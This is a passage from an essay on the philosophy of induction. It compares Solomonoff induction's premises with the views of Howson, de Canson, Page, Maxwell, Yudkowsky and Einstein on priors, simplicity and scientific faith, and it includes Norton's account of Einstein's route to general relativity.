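- a working commitment that guides inquiry, or
- a confidence that no evidence could shift.

None of the three premises has been proved. Finite data can't establish that the world follows computable laws. Hume argued that any inference from experience that regularities will last already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Attempts to derive a preference for simplicity start from assumptions that already favour simple hypotheses.

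Accepting the premises doesn't require ignoring evidence. Physicists can calculate what their best theories predict, and many regularities have lasted for as long as people have checked. The same observations also fit rival premises, such as that the regularities will end tomorrow, so the evidence doesn't favor either the premises or their rivals.

The premises also guide inquiry. When nineteenth-century astronomers found irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, they looked for a cause they could calculate and discovered Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also irregular, and Einstein's general relativity, a new theory of gravity, later explained it. Astronomers didn't conclude in either case that the planet followed no law. Committing to the premises in this way doesn't require believing them, since someone can search for a law while doubting that there is one.

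### Beliefs that a Solomonoff reasoner can't change

The three premises differ in how far evidence could shift them. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), the philosopher Colin Howson calls a prior *dogmatic* about a hypothesis if it gives the hypothesis probability 0 or 1, because Bayes' rule cannot change either value.

The universal prior M gives some weight to programs that break regularities and to the hypothesis of a fair coin, so it doesn't treat lasting regularities as certain. A Solomonoff reasoner whose record showed no pattern would stop expecting one.

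The preference for simplicity is harder to classify. A Solomonoff reasoner can learn that simple answers are usually wrong in some area. If the record contains many puzzles from a book in which the obvious continuation is always wrong, a short program can encode that rule, and M's predictions will come to follow it. But evidence can't change how much M favours a short program over longer ones that have fitted the record equally well.

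M assigns probability zero to some uncomputable laws, such as the law that the record will follow the halting problem's answers forever, and no finite amount of data can raise that probability.

Howson argues that some dogmatism of this kind is unavoidable. Probabilities have a finite total, so at most as many incompatible hypotheses as there are whole numbers can have a probability above zero. There are more infinite sequences of 0s and 1s than whole numbers, so every prior gives almost all of these sequences a probability of zero. Infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, don't help. If a hypothesis predicts the data with certainty, Bayes' rule divides its prior by the probability of the data. When the prior is infinitesimal and the probability of the data is an ordinary positive number, the result is still infinitesimal.

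The halting sequence has an exact definition even though no program can print it. M therefore cannot be defended by claiming that only computable sequences count as genuine hypotheses because nobody can specify the others. Howson rejects this defence for another reason: it restricts language arbitrarily, since mathematicians routinely reason about larger classes.

People who use Solomonoff induction don't have to treat its premises as beyond revision. If the alien box kept passing its tests, they could replace M with a mixture over a longer list of hypotheses, although M contains no rule for doing this.

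### Howson's conditional justification

Howson agrees with Hume that no argument from observations alone can support a conclusion about the future. He still holds that some inductive inferences are sound in the way that deductive ones are. A valid deduction shows that anyone who accepts its premises must also accept the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the premises are true.

In Howson's view, the prior is a premise of an inductive inference. On the toy machine, for example, "all ones" starts with 16 times the weight of "four ones, then zeros". To be consistent, anyone who accepts those weights and observes 1111 must give the next 1 a probability of 16/17. But logic gives no reason to accept the weights. Howson says that nobody can justify such starting points "in any absolute sense". As in deduction, he writes, "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out", where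 synthetic judgements are claims that logic alone can't settle.

Howson illustrates this with Goodman's grue. If emeralds keep being green, "always green" eventually becomes the most probable hypothesis, but he points out that this happens only because someone decided beforehand to give it a positive probability. Every prior has to give almost all sequences zero probability, and choosing "always green" as an exception is the kind of inductive assumption that Hume expected to find in any argument for induction.

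On this account, anyone who uses Solomonoff induction takes its prior on faith, in the sense of accepting it without proof. Only the prior requires faith, because the rest is calculation.

### De Canson's criticism

Howson presents his view as an elaboration of ideas from Hume and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, disputes this history. On the reading of Hume that best suits Howson, Hume wanted to know which part of the mind draws inductive inferences, not which of them are sound, and his answer was custom.

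Ramsey compared probability with formal logic, but only as a test of whether someone's beliefs at a single time are consistent. He thought that learning about the world needed a different logic, and he decided that Bayesian updating couldn't provide it. Updated beliefs would be justified only if the initial ones were, and he considered it meaningless to ask whether initial beliefs are justified. He turned instead to habits of thought that mostly lead to true beliefs.

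De Canson finds better support for Howson in the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that people can't begin an inquiry by doubting everything and have to start from the beliefs they already have. On this view, only changes of belief need justification. Howson could then say that Bayesians have to defend their rule for revising a prior, but not the prior itself.

The rule, *conditionalisation*, is that after learning E, a person's new probability for any claim should equal their old probability for that claim given E. For example, if someone gives a six a probability of 1/3 given that a die lands on an even number, they should give it 1/3 after learning that the number is even. People who follow the rule keep as much of their old view as the evidence allows.

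De Canson argues that nobody can justify this rule while leaving the prior unjustified. On a weak reading, the rule forbids only the combination of having a certain prior and failing to update it in the prescribed way, so it doesn't tell anyone which beliefs to end up with. On a strong reading, anyone who has the prior ought to adopt the updated beliefs, which is the advice Howson's account needs. But there is no reason to stay as close as possible to one's old beliefs if they are only prejudices, so anyone who defends the strong reading is also endorsing the prior.

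This is a good objection to the idea that people can use Howson's logic to work out what to expect. Suppose someone has used an ordinary universal machine while observing a million ones. If they now replace it with one built to favour a switch at this point, they will expect a 0. The weak reading gives no reason to prefer the old machine, and the strong reading gives one only if the old machine deserved their trust.

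The objection doesn't refute a more modest version of Howson's view. Valid deductions don't oblige anyone to believe an absurd conclusion either, because people can reject a premise instead, but logic can still show which beliefs are consistent with each other. Sterkenburg notes that Howson didn't treat conditionalisation as a core principle of Bayesianism, and de Canson acknowledges that the reconstructed view goes beyond what Howson claimed. Sterkenburg's conclusion that there is no universal prior doesn't depend on who is right.

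### Simplicity in science and religion

In *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity*, the physicist Don Page (2008) calls the preference for simplicity a faith and argues that science and religion share it. A complete theory determines how probable the observations are if the theory is true, but it doesn't determine its own prior probability. Page says scientists express their faith when they give simpler theories higher priors that they can neither prove nor derive from observations.

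Page's example is the sequence of whole numbers from 1 to 10. Most people expect 11 next, but these are also the first ten numbers divisible by the sum of their digits, and the next of those is 12. He thinks people choose the counting numbers because they find that rule simpler.

Page suggests that religion developed from the same preference for simplicity. People already explained campfires and attacks by the intentions of other people, so they could explain storms and floods by the intentions of gods without adding another type of cause. Monotheists later reduced the number of gods to one, and atheists such as Richard Dawkins have reduced it to zero. Page considers it debatable whether monotheism or atheism gives the simpler explanation of everything we observe.

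Page also thinks that people rely on simplicity when they trust their memories. He once flew over an abandoned village in Alaska where he had lived as a child, and the river looked much as he remembered it 50 years later. He can't prove that the match wasn't a coincidence among his present experiences, but it is simpler to suppose that the river and his childhood were real. This affects the premise that regularities last, because people know about past regularities only from memories and records. If Page is right, they already rely on simplicity when they accept that the sun rose yesterday.

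Page's comparison shows that scientists and religious believers can share an unproved premise, but not that their conclusions are equally well supported, because people who prefer simple hypotheses still have to work out which ones are simple. Thomas Aquinas, whom Page cites, taught that God is simple in the sense of having no parts. Solomonoff induction instead measures simplicity by program length, and a program that predicted storms from a god's intentions would have to describe the god's mind, which would add to its length.

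### Assumptions that physicists can revise

In *Simplicity*, the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2000) argues that physicists assume the universe is comprehensible. He thinks scientists should state this assumption openly so that people can criticise and improve it, a view he calls *aim-oriented empiricism*.

An example from Richard Feynman shows why a short formula isn't enough to make a theory simple. In a hypothetical universe with a million million unrelated laws, each law can be written as a quantity that must equal zero. Squaring these quantities and adding them gives a total, A, which is zero only if every law holds, so the complete theory of this universe can be written as "A = 0".

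Maxwell therefore judges theories by their content. He calls a theory simple to the extent that the same laws apply to everything. A theory falls short if its content differs between regions of space and time, as it does with a law that turns emeralds blue at T, so his idea of simplicity includes a preference for lasting regularities. Someone who grew up with the word "grue" could still object that emeralds follow the same law throughout if they stay grue, so Maxwell also has to assume something about which properties belong in the laws.

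He arranges the assumptions of physics in ten levels. Level 1 contains the observations and level 2 the accepted theories. The others contain increasingly modest claims about the universe:

| Level | Assumption |
|---|---|
| 3 | The best current blueprint for a unified theory is correct |
| 4 | One unified set of physical laws governs all change, with or without chance |
| 5 | Something knowable explains all change, such as physical laws, a god or a cosmic purpose |
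| 6–7 | Assuming that the universe is wholly or partly comprehensible helps people learn about it |
| 8 | People can discover some assumption about the universe that helps knowledge grow |
| 9 | People can use what they learn nearby to learn about the rest of the universe |
| 10 | People know something about their surroundings and can learn more |

From level 3 onward, each assumption implies the next, so the later ones claim less and are less likely to be false. Maxwell expects physicists to replace the blueprint at level 3, as they have done several times. They once assumed that the world consists of hard particles that interact only by contact, then of point particles that exert forces at a distance, and then of fields.

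The assumption at level 10 is easy to accept for a reason similar to Reichenbach's, since people who can't learn anything lose little by trying. This reasoning doesn't apply to level 4, because people could learn a lot in a world with several unrelated sets of laws. The best evidence for level 4 is that physicists have often unified their theories, but expecting them to keep doing so is itself an induction.

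Maxwell's hierarchy describes a commitment that guides inquiry and that people can change, but it doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. The hierarchy allows an uncomputable law, because level 4 requires only that unified laws govern what happens, not that a program can calculate the result.

### Using induction to examine induction

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky responds to people who defend their beliefs against scientists' criticism by saying that science also depends on faith. He admits that Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem of induction, since its predictions depend on the prior.

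Yudkowsky nevertheless treats "Should I trust Occam's razor?" as an ordinary question, asking how well the razor has worked, what mathematical arguments support it and whether it seems suited to our universe. He examines his own brain in the same way. Natural selection shaped human brains to survive on the savanna, not to do mathematics, which is a reason for doubt. But it would also have eliminated brains that always expected the opposite of what they had experienced.

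This reasoning is circular. Yudkowsky expects the future to resemble the past because this has worked before, and he explains why it worked by assuming that the universe is simple. But a circular argument that uses a rule to evaluate itself differs from one that includes its conclusion among its premises, because the rule can fail the evaluation. If inductive predictions had usually failed, that record would be inductive evidence against relying on induction.

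To show what is wrong with the first kind, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The sheet supports itself, but nothing about how the sentences got there connects them with helium. By contrast, he can explain how brains that learn from experience could come to represent the world accurately, although he has to use his own brain to judge the explanation.

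He applies the same test to people who believe the Bible because it says it is the word of God. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemists discovered it, he would take its claims about its own origin more seriously. He accepts using a source to help assess itself, but objects to exempting a belief from further questions, which is what he means by blind faith. In practice, he says, people lose their religion by noticing problems, such as unanswered prayers, while they still believe, rather than by first emptying their minds of all assumptions.

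A follow-up essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, mentions that a reader compared this view with the philosopher William Bartley's pan-critical rationalism. Bartley thought that rational people should keep all their beliefs open to criticism, including their belief in criticism.

### A reasoner who expects the opposite

Yudkowsky himself describes hypothetical people who could use the same kind of defence. They believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. When asked why they keep using this rule, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own standard is a good reason to expect it to work next time.

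Success gives an inductive reasoner more reason to trust induction, but it gives followers of the opposite rule less reason to trust theirs, so they can be confident in it only as long as it keeps failing. This doesn't refute them, because they expect the failures to stop. Their poor record is a reason against the rule only for someone who already thinks that past failures make future ones more likely.

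Expecting the opposite of experience is also hard to define. One version reverses Laplace's rule, so that after n ones the probability of another 1 is 1/(n + 2). On ten ones in a row, the reversed rule has a total log loss of about 25 bits, compared with 3.5 for Laplace's. But on 101010… it does better than Laplace's rule because it gives a higher probability to whichever symbol has been rarer. Someone who uses it therefore still relies on a regularity, namely that the symbols balance out. The reversed rule is computable, so M includes it as a hypothesis and gives it less weight if the symbols don't balance out.

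This helps only if one starts with M or a similar prior. Someone who gives the reversed rule a probability of 1 will never abandon it. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument could persuade every possible mind, and says he cares about getting close to the truth, not about convincing a philosopher who starts with no assumptions. His defence explains why inductive reasoners can examine their methods and keep using them, but gives people who follow the reversed rule no reason to change.

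Bertrand Russell found this kind of result intolerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he thought that if Hume's problem had no solution, there would be "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". That goes too far if he meant no difference at all, because the people with the opposite rule have made much worse predictions so far, and both sides can agree on that. There is still no neutral justification for inferring from this record which rule will predict better in the future.

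### How small a prior is enough

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to reduce the faith that science needs to two beliefs. The first is that the hypothesis "induction works" has a prior probability that isn't "super-exponentially tiny". The second is that a certain very large infinite ordering is well-ordered, meaning that every descending sequence in it ends. Believing this amounts to trusting a mathematical system of a certain strength. Stronger systems can prove that weaker ones are consistent, but there is no such proof for the strongest system that someone uses.

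Faith in induction, in this sense, requires only that people don't rule induction out, which makes it almost the opposite of unshakable confidence. For example, suppose someone is nearly certain that the world produces random bits and gives a particular orderly pattern a prior of only 2^(−100), or less than one part in 10^30. The orderly hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty, while the random one gives it a probability of 1/2, so each bit that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of order. After 100 such bits the odds are even, and after 120 they are about a million to one.

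A small enough prior would still prevent learning in practice. If the prior were 2^(−2^100), the person would need about 10^30 orderly bits to reach even odds. People also have to trust their memories, because otherwise they would have no record of 120 orderly bits.

The calculation shows that order can overtake randomness, but "order until tomorrow" gains just as fast as "order for ever". Suppose the same person gives a prior of 2^(−90) to the hypothesis that the bits will follow the pattern until tomorrow and then do the opposite. After 120 orderly bits, the weights are as follows:

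| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of the 120 bits | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | almost 1 | 2^(−120) | about 2^(−120) |
| Order for ever | 2^(−100) | 1 | 2^(−100) |
| Order until tomorrow | 2^(−90) | 1 | 2^(−90) |

"Order for ever" is now about a million times as probable as random bits, so the person has learned that the world is orderly. But "order until tomorrow" is still 1,024 times as probable as "order for ever", as it was at the start. The person meets Yudkowsky's condition but is about 99.9% sure that the pattern will break tomorrow.

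If the pattern continues tomorrow, the hypothesis that it breaks tomorrow is refuted, and if the pattern continues long enough, the person will come to believe in lasting order. Yudkowsky's condition is therefore enough for learning in the long run. To expect order tomorrow, the person must also give lasting order more weight than a break tomorrow before seeing any data. Solomonoff's weights do this on an ordinary universal machine.

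## What Einstein meant by the faith of scientists, and how far it matches

Yudkowsky's condition requires only that people not rule induction out. Albert Einstein's best-known remark about the faith of scientists, written in 1941, also concerns a possibility. He couldn't conceive of a genuine scientist without a "profound faith" in the possibility that the world's rules are "comprehensible to reason". He explained this faith to several audiences in pieces collected in *Ideas and Opinions* (1954). Einstein died in 1955, five years before Solomonoff's first report on induction, so he wasn't commenting on Solomonoff's method. Similarities between his remarks and the method's premises don't show that he influenced it.

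### Religious feeling as a motive for research

Einstein published "Religion and Science" in the *New York Times Magazine* on 9 November 1930. He traces religion first to fear and later to a wish for guidance and moral order, and says that people at both stages imagine a God who resembles a person. He also describes a rarer state, "cosmic religious feeling", which involves no dogma or personal God. Someone in this state senses the order of nature and wants to experience the universe as a single whole.

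Einstein considered this feeling the strongest and noblest motive for research. He thought Kepler and Newton were able to spend years of solitary work on the motions of the planets only because they were deeply convinced that the universe is rational.

His own history helps to explain what he meant by "religious". According to *Einstein's Religiosity and the Role of Religion in His Private Life*, he gave up his childhood religion at twelve, after popular science books convinced him that many biblical stories couldn't be true. At a dinner in Berlin in 1927, the critic Alfred Kerr was astonished to hear that Einstein was deeply religious. Einstein answered that something people can't explain remains behind everything they can work out about nature, and that his religion was veneration for it.

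### The Herbert Spencer lecture

In his Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford on 10 June 1933, Einstein argued that physicists can't deduce the basic concepts of a theory from observations and have to invent them. To find the right ones, he recommended looking for mathematical simplicity. He said that "experience hitherto" justified the belief that nature is "the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, traces how he arrived at this view.

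Einstein gave two examples. Suppose space-time has a metric, a rule that gives the distances between neighbouring points, of a kind that can describe curved space. If physicists look for the simplest laws such a metric can obey, they get Einstein's theory of gravitation for empty space. If they add a suitable field and look for its simplest laws, they get Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Einstein used simplicity to choose which theories to test, but he held that only experience can show whether a theory is physically useful.

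### How general relativity changed his mind

Norton shows that the young Einstein was hostile to this way of doing physics. In January 1912 Max Abraham published a theory of gravitation that extended Newton's equations from three dimensions to four by adding a matching term for time. Its beauty impressed Einstein for two weeks. But if the speed of light is constant, the gravitational potential can't change along the path of a falling body, so the theory covers only trivial cases. Abraham therefore let the speed of light vary, and Einstein showed that this made the theory incompatible with special relativity even over the smallest distances. He complained to a friend that Abraham had worked formally, "without thinking physically".

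That August Einstein began to learn tensor calculus, the mathematics of curved spaces, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. He then searched for the equations of general relativity by two routes, using each to check the other. The physical route started from requirements such as the conservation of energy and agreement with Newton's theory when gravity is weak. The mathematical route started from expressions that keep the same form in every coordinate system. The two routes agreed on the law of energy conservation, and he wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the notebook page.

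The two routes seemed to conflict over the equations that determine how matter curves space-time. In 1913 Einstein chose the physical route and published equations that didn't keep their form in every coordinate system. He struggled with them for over two years. In September 1915 he found that they failed for rotating coordinates, and in November he returned to the mathematical route. Within a month he had the final equations, and his theory explained Mercury's orbit without any arbitrary assumptions.

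David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, was close to the same result. Einstein told Hilbert that he and Grossmann had considered the right equations three years earlier. Norton argues that this experience taught Einstein to trust simplicity, because neglecting it had delayed his theory by three years and almost lost him the credit. In 1938 Einstein wrote to the physicist Cornelius Lanczos that the problem of gravitation had turned him from a sceptical empiricist into "a believing rationalist".

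The episode gave Einstein at least as much reason to check his physical assumptions more carefully as to decide that nature prefers simple mathematics. As Norton explains, the physical requirements seemed to conflict with the mathematics only because Einstein had stated them too strictly, above all by assuming that space must be exactly flat where gravity is weak. Stated correctly, they would have allowed the right equations too.

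### Testing the method

Einstein's 1933 argument was itself an induction. Simple laws had worked so far, so he expected the undiscovered ones to be simple too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to such arguments. One is that physicists may have solved the problems with simple answers first. Early in the twentieth century, for example, they thought matter consisted only of protons and electrons, but they later had to add neutrons, neutrinos and two nuclear forces.

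A fair test also has to count the simple theories that failed, such as Abraham's. Another elegant theory that failed was Hermann Weyl's 1918 proposal to unify gravitation and electromagnetism. Einstein called it a stroke of genius but rejected it because it implied that the rate of a clock depends on where the clock has been. Atoms of the same element would then emit light at different frequencies if they had different histories, but observed atoms emit at sharply defined frequencies.

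Using the record of past physics to justify a preference for simple laws is also circular, in the way Hume identified. The record up to 1933 fits "laws are simple" and "the laws found before 1933 are simple and the rest are complicated" equally well. Choosing the first because it is simpler already relies on the preference that the record was supposed to justify.

Norton adds that mathematicians adapt their formalisms to successful theories. Physicists struggled with quantum theory for a quarter of a century before several new formalisms appeared from 1925, and finding a natural one took further work. Tensor calculus helps Einstein's case because it was available before general relativity, although mathematicians later developed it further to suit his theory. A theory that looks simple today may not have looked simple in the mathematics available to the people searching for it.

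Einstein later used his method again, searching for a unified field theory by looking for the mathematically simplest equations (Norton 2020, *Philosophy in Einstein's Science*). After decades of work, he hadn't found a theory that other physicists accepted. One success and one long failure are too few to show how reliable the method is. The failure also doesn't show that nature has no simple unified laws, because Einstein may have been using the wrong formalism. For instance, people who look for simple equations in the mathematics of classical mechanics are unlikely to write down quantum theory. But this defence makes the method less useful, since physicists would need to choose the right formalism before simplicity could guide them.

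### The comprehensibility of the world

When Einstein received the Franklin Medal in Philadelphia in May 1935, he told the organisers that he had nothing to say. According to Time magazine, he made up for his silence by publishing *Physics and Reality* in the Franklin Institute's journal the following year. In it he expresses awe that people can put their sense experiences in order by thinking, which means inventing concepts and connecting them with one another and with experience. He calls the world's comprehensibility its "eternal mystery", which he thinks people will never understand.

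Einstein's remark about the "profound faith" of scientists comes from an essay for a New York conference on science, philosophy and religion, which published it in 1941. The same essay contains the line "science without religion is lame, religion without science is blind". Science aims to find general laws of nature, and Einstein wrote that the absolutely general validity of these laws is "required—not proven". He called this requirement "mainly a program" and wrote that faith in its success is "only founded on partial successes", so the faith he described has some support from results and is not simply a decision to believe in universal laws.

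Einstein's examples of partial success were accurate calculations of the planets' paths from a few simple laws, and predictions of how a new electric motor or radio would work. Nobody could then predict the weather even a few days ahead, but he attributed this to the number of factors involved, not a lack of order in nature. Forecasters now routinely make such predictions with computers, which supports his explanation.

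Einstein admitted in the same essay that science could never refute the belief in a God who interferes with nature, because believers can always retreat to areas that scientists haven't yet explained. He warned religious teachers against doing this, because a doctrine that can survive "only in the dark" will lose its influence on people. People who believe in universal laws can similarly blame any failed prediction on too many unknown factors, but they can also point to successful predictions, such as those of the planets' paths. So the faith he describes in 1941 is a working commitment that he couldn't prove but could support with evidence.

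*On the Rational Order of the World* is a letter Einstein wrote on 30 March 1952 to Maurice Solovine, a friend with whom he had read Hume. Solovine found it strange to call the world's comprehensibility a miracle. Einstein replied that "a priori one should expect a chaotic world". People can impose some order on anything, as they do when they arrange words alphabetically, but Einstein thought the success of Newton's theory of gravitation depended on order in the world itself.

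### Comprehensible laws and computable laws

Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, the year Einstein published "Physics and Reality", but comprehensibility in Einstein's sense doesn't depend on Turing's definition. A law can be comprehensible without being computable. For example, the halting sequence can be defined in one sentence, but no program can compute it.

A law can also be computable without being comprehensible. If the shortest program for it had 10^30 bits, reading it at a billion bits per second would take about 30 trillion years. Solomonoff's convergence theorem would still apply, but its limit on total error would be far too large to be useful. Einstein's faith therefore rules out some extremely complicated laws that Solomonoff's premise allows, and it doesn't clearly rule out uncomputable ones.

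Einstein also expected strict causation, while Solomonoff's theorem allows laws that involve chance. In a short piece published in 1934, Einstein wrote that the scientist sees the future as "every whit as necessary and determined as the past". Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many measurements, but Einstein told the physicist Max Born in 1926 that he was convinced God doesn't play dice. Norton explains that Einstein regarded a failure of determinism as a failure of causality, a view common in the nineteenth century.

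In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum theory is incomplete. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measuring the position of one reveals the other's, however far apart they are. If the measurement can't affect the distant particle, that particle must have had a definite position all along, which the quantum description leaves out. This argument assumes that distant measurements have no instant effects and that separated particles have independent properties. John Bell later proved that no theory can keep both assumptions and match the predictions of quantum theory. Most physicists gave up these assumptions. Bell's result still allows a deterministic theory that gives up at least one of them.

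In *Einstein's Concept of Rationality in Science and Religion*, Fleming quotes Einstein admitting that people could believe without contradiction that physics will never go beyond quantum probabilities. Einstein rejected this belief because it went against his "scientific instinct". The universal prior M has no such bias against chance.

A Solomonoff reasoner could still come to agree with Einstein if a hidden deterministic law kept predicting the outcomes correctly. Suppose quantum theory gives each measurement two equally probable outcomes, and the hidden law takes 1,000 more bits to describe than those probabilities. The reasoner would begin to favor the law over the probabilities after about 1,000 measurements. If no short program predicts the outcomes, the reasoner keeps giving each a probability of about 1/2.

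### Laws without exceptions and the expectation of order

Both Einstein and a Solomonoff reasoner expect regularities to last, but they treat exceptions differently. Einstein required laws to be generally valid. If a supposed law failed tomorrow, physicists who followed his program would conclude that it was not the real law, and would look for a more general one that explained the failure. Solomonoff induction has no such requirement, so "ones until T, then zeros" is as much a law as "ones for ever", though it starts with less weight.

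Einstein's appeal to partial successes doesn't escape Hume's circle. Einstein knew Hume's work well and credited Hume and Ernst Mach with helping him find special relativity. In the 1933 lecture he accepted that logic alone can't give knowledge of the world. In the 1941 essay he claimed only that his program had partly succeeded, which Hume could have accepted.

The expectation of chaos in Einstein's letter to Solovine is a larger difference from Solomonoff induction. If it means treating all sequences of observations as equally probable, it amounts to the fair-coin prior, which gives a run of a million ones a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). But if "ones for ever" has a 20-bit program, Solomonoff's prior M gives the same run a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Order is therefore much less surprising to a Solomonoff reasoner than it was to Einstein. This doesn't solve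 his mystery, because order is less surprising only as a result of the choice of prior.

### Simple concepts and short programs

In the 1941 essay, Einstein describes the search for simplicity as an attempt to explain phenomena with "the smallest possible number of mutually independent conceptual elements". This count can disagree with program length. Suppose one theory has a single law containing an arbitrary 30-digit constant, and a rival has five independent laws of 10 bits each. The single law has fewer independent parts, but its constant alone takes about 100 bits, while all five laws together take 50. Solomonoff induction therefore gives the five-law theory at least 2^50, or about 10^15, times as much weight. Einstein would probably have disliked the constant too, but a count of concepts doesn't penalise its extra digits.

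The simplicity of an equation depends on the formalism physicists write it in, just as program length depends on the universal machine. Einstein believed that there was a right way to find theories and that people could find it. He supported this with the success of general relativity, but that success doesn't show how to choose a formalism for the next theory.

Einstein and Solomonoff also used simplicity at different stages. Einstein insisted that "there is no way from experience to the construction of a theory", so people have to invent theories before they can test them. A Solomonoff reasoner doesn't need to invent theories, because it starts with every computable hypothesis and uses simplicity to determine how much weight each one gets. Einstein used simplicity to help with the harder problem of finding a hypothesis worth testing among far more possibilities than anyone could examine.

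### A motive and a set of weights

Scientists need a reason to keep searching for laws when they don't know whether they will succeed. Einstein's faith gives them one, and it includes a commitment to the value of truth. In a 1939 address at Princeton Theological Seminary, Einstein argued that knowledge of facts can't show that people ought to seek knowledge. The universal prior contains nothing comparable, because it concerns only which observations to expect. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power also doesn't have to persist through a long search.

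The prior directly affects predictions, as it did on the toy machine. Einstein, however, wrote in a 1948 reply to a greeting from a club of liberal ministers in New York that scientific results are "entirely independent from religious or moral considerations". He thought great scientists needed a strong emotional conviction that reason could make sense of the universe, but this conviction wasn't supposed to decide which theories they accepted.

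His response to quantum theory shows how hard it is to separate the two. He recognised the theory as a major achievement, and his 1935 argument relied on its predictions. But he was convinced that nature is strictly causal, so he believed that a more complete theory existed and spent much of his later life looking for it. Here his faith acted much like a prior, because it made him favour one of two views that the existing observations couldn't distinguish.
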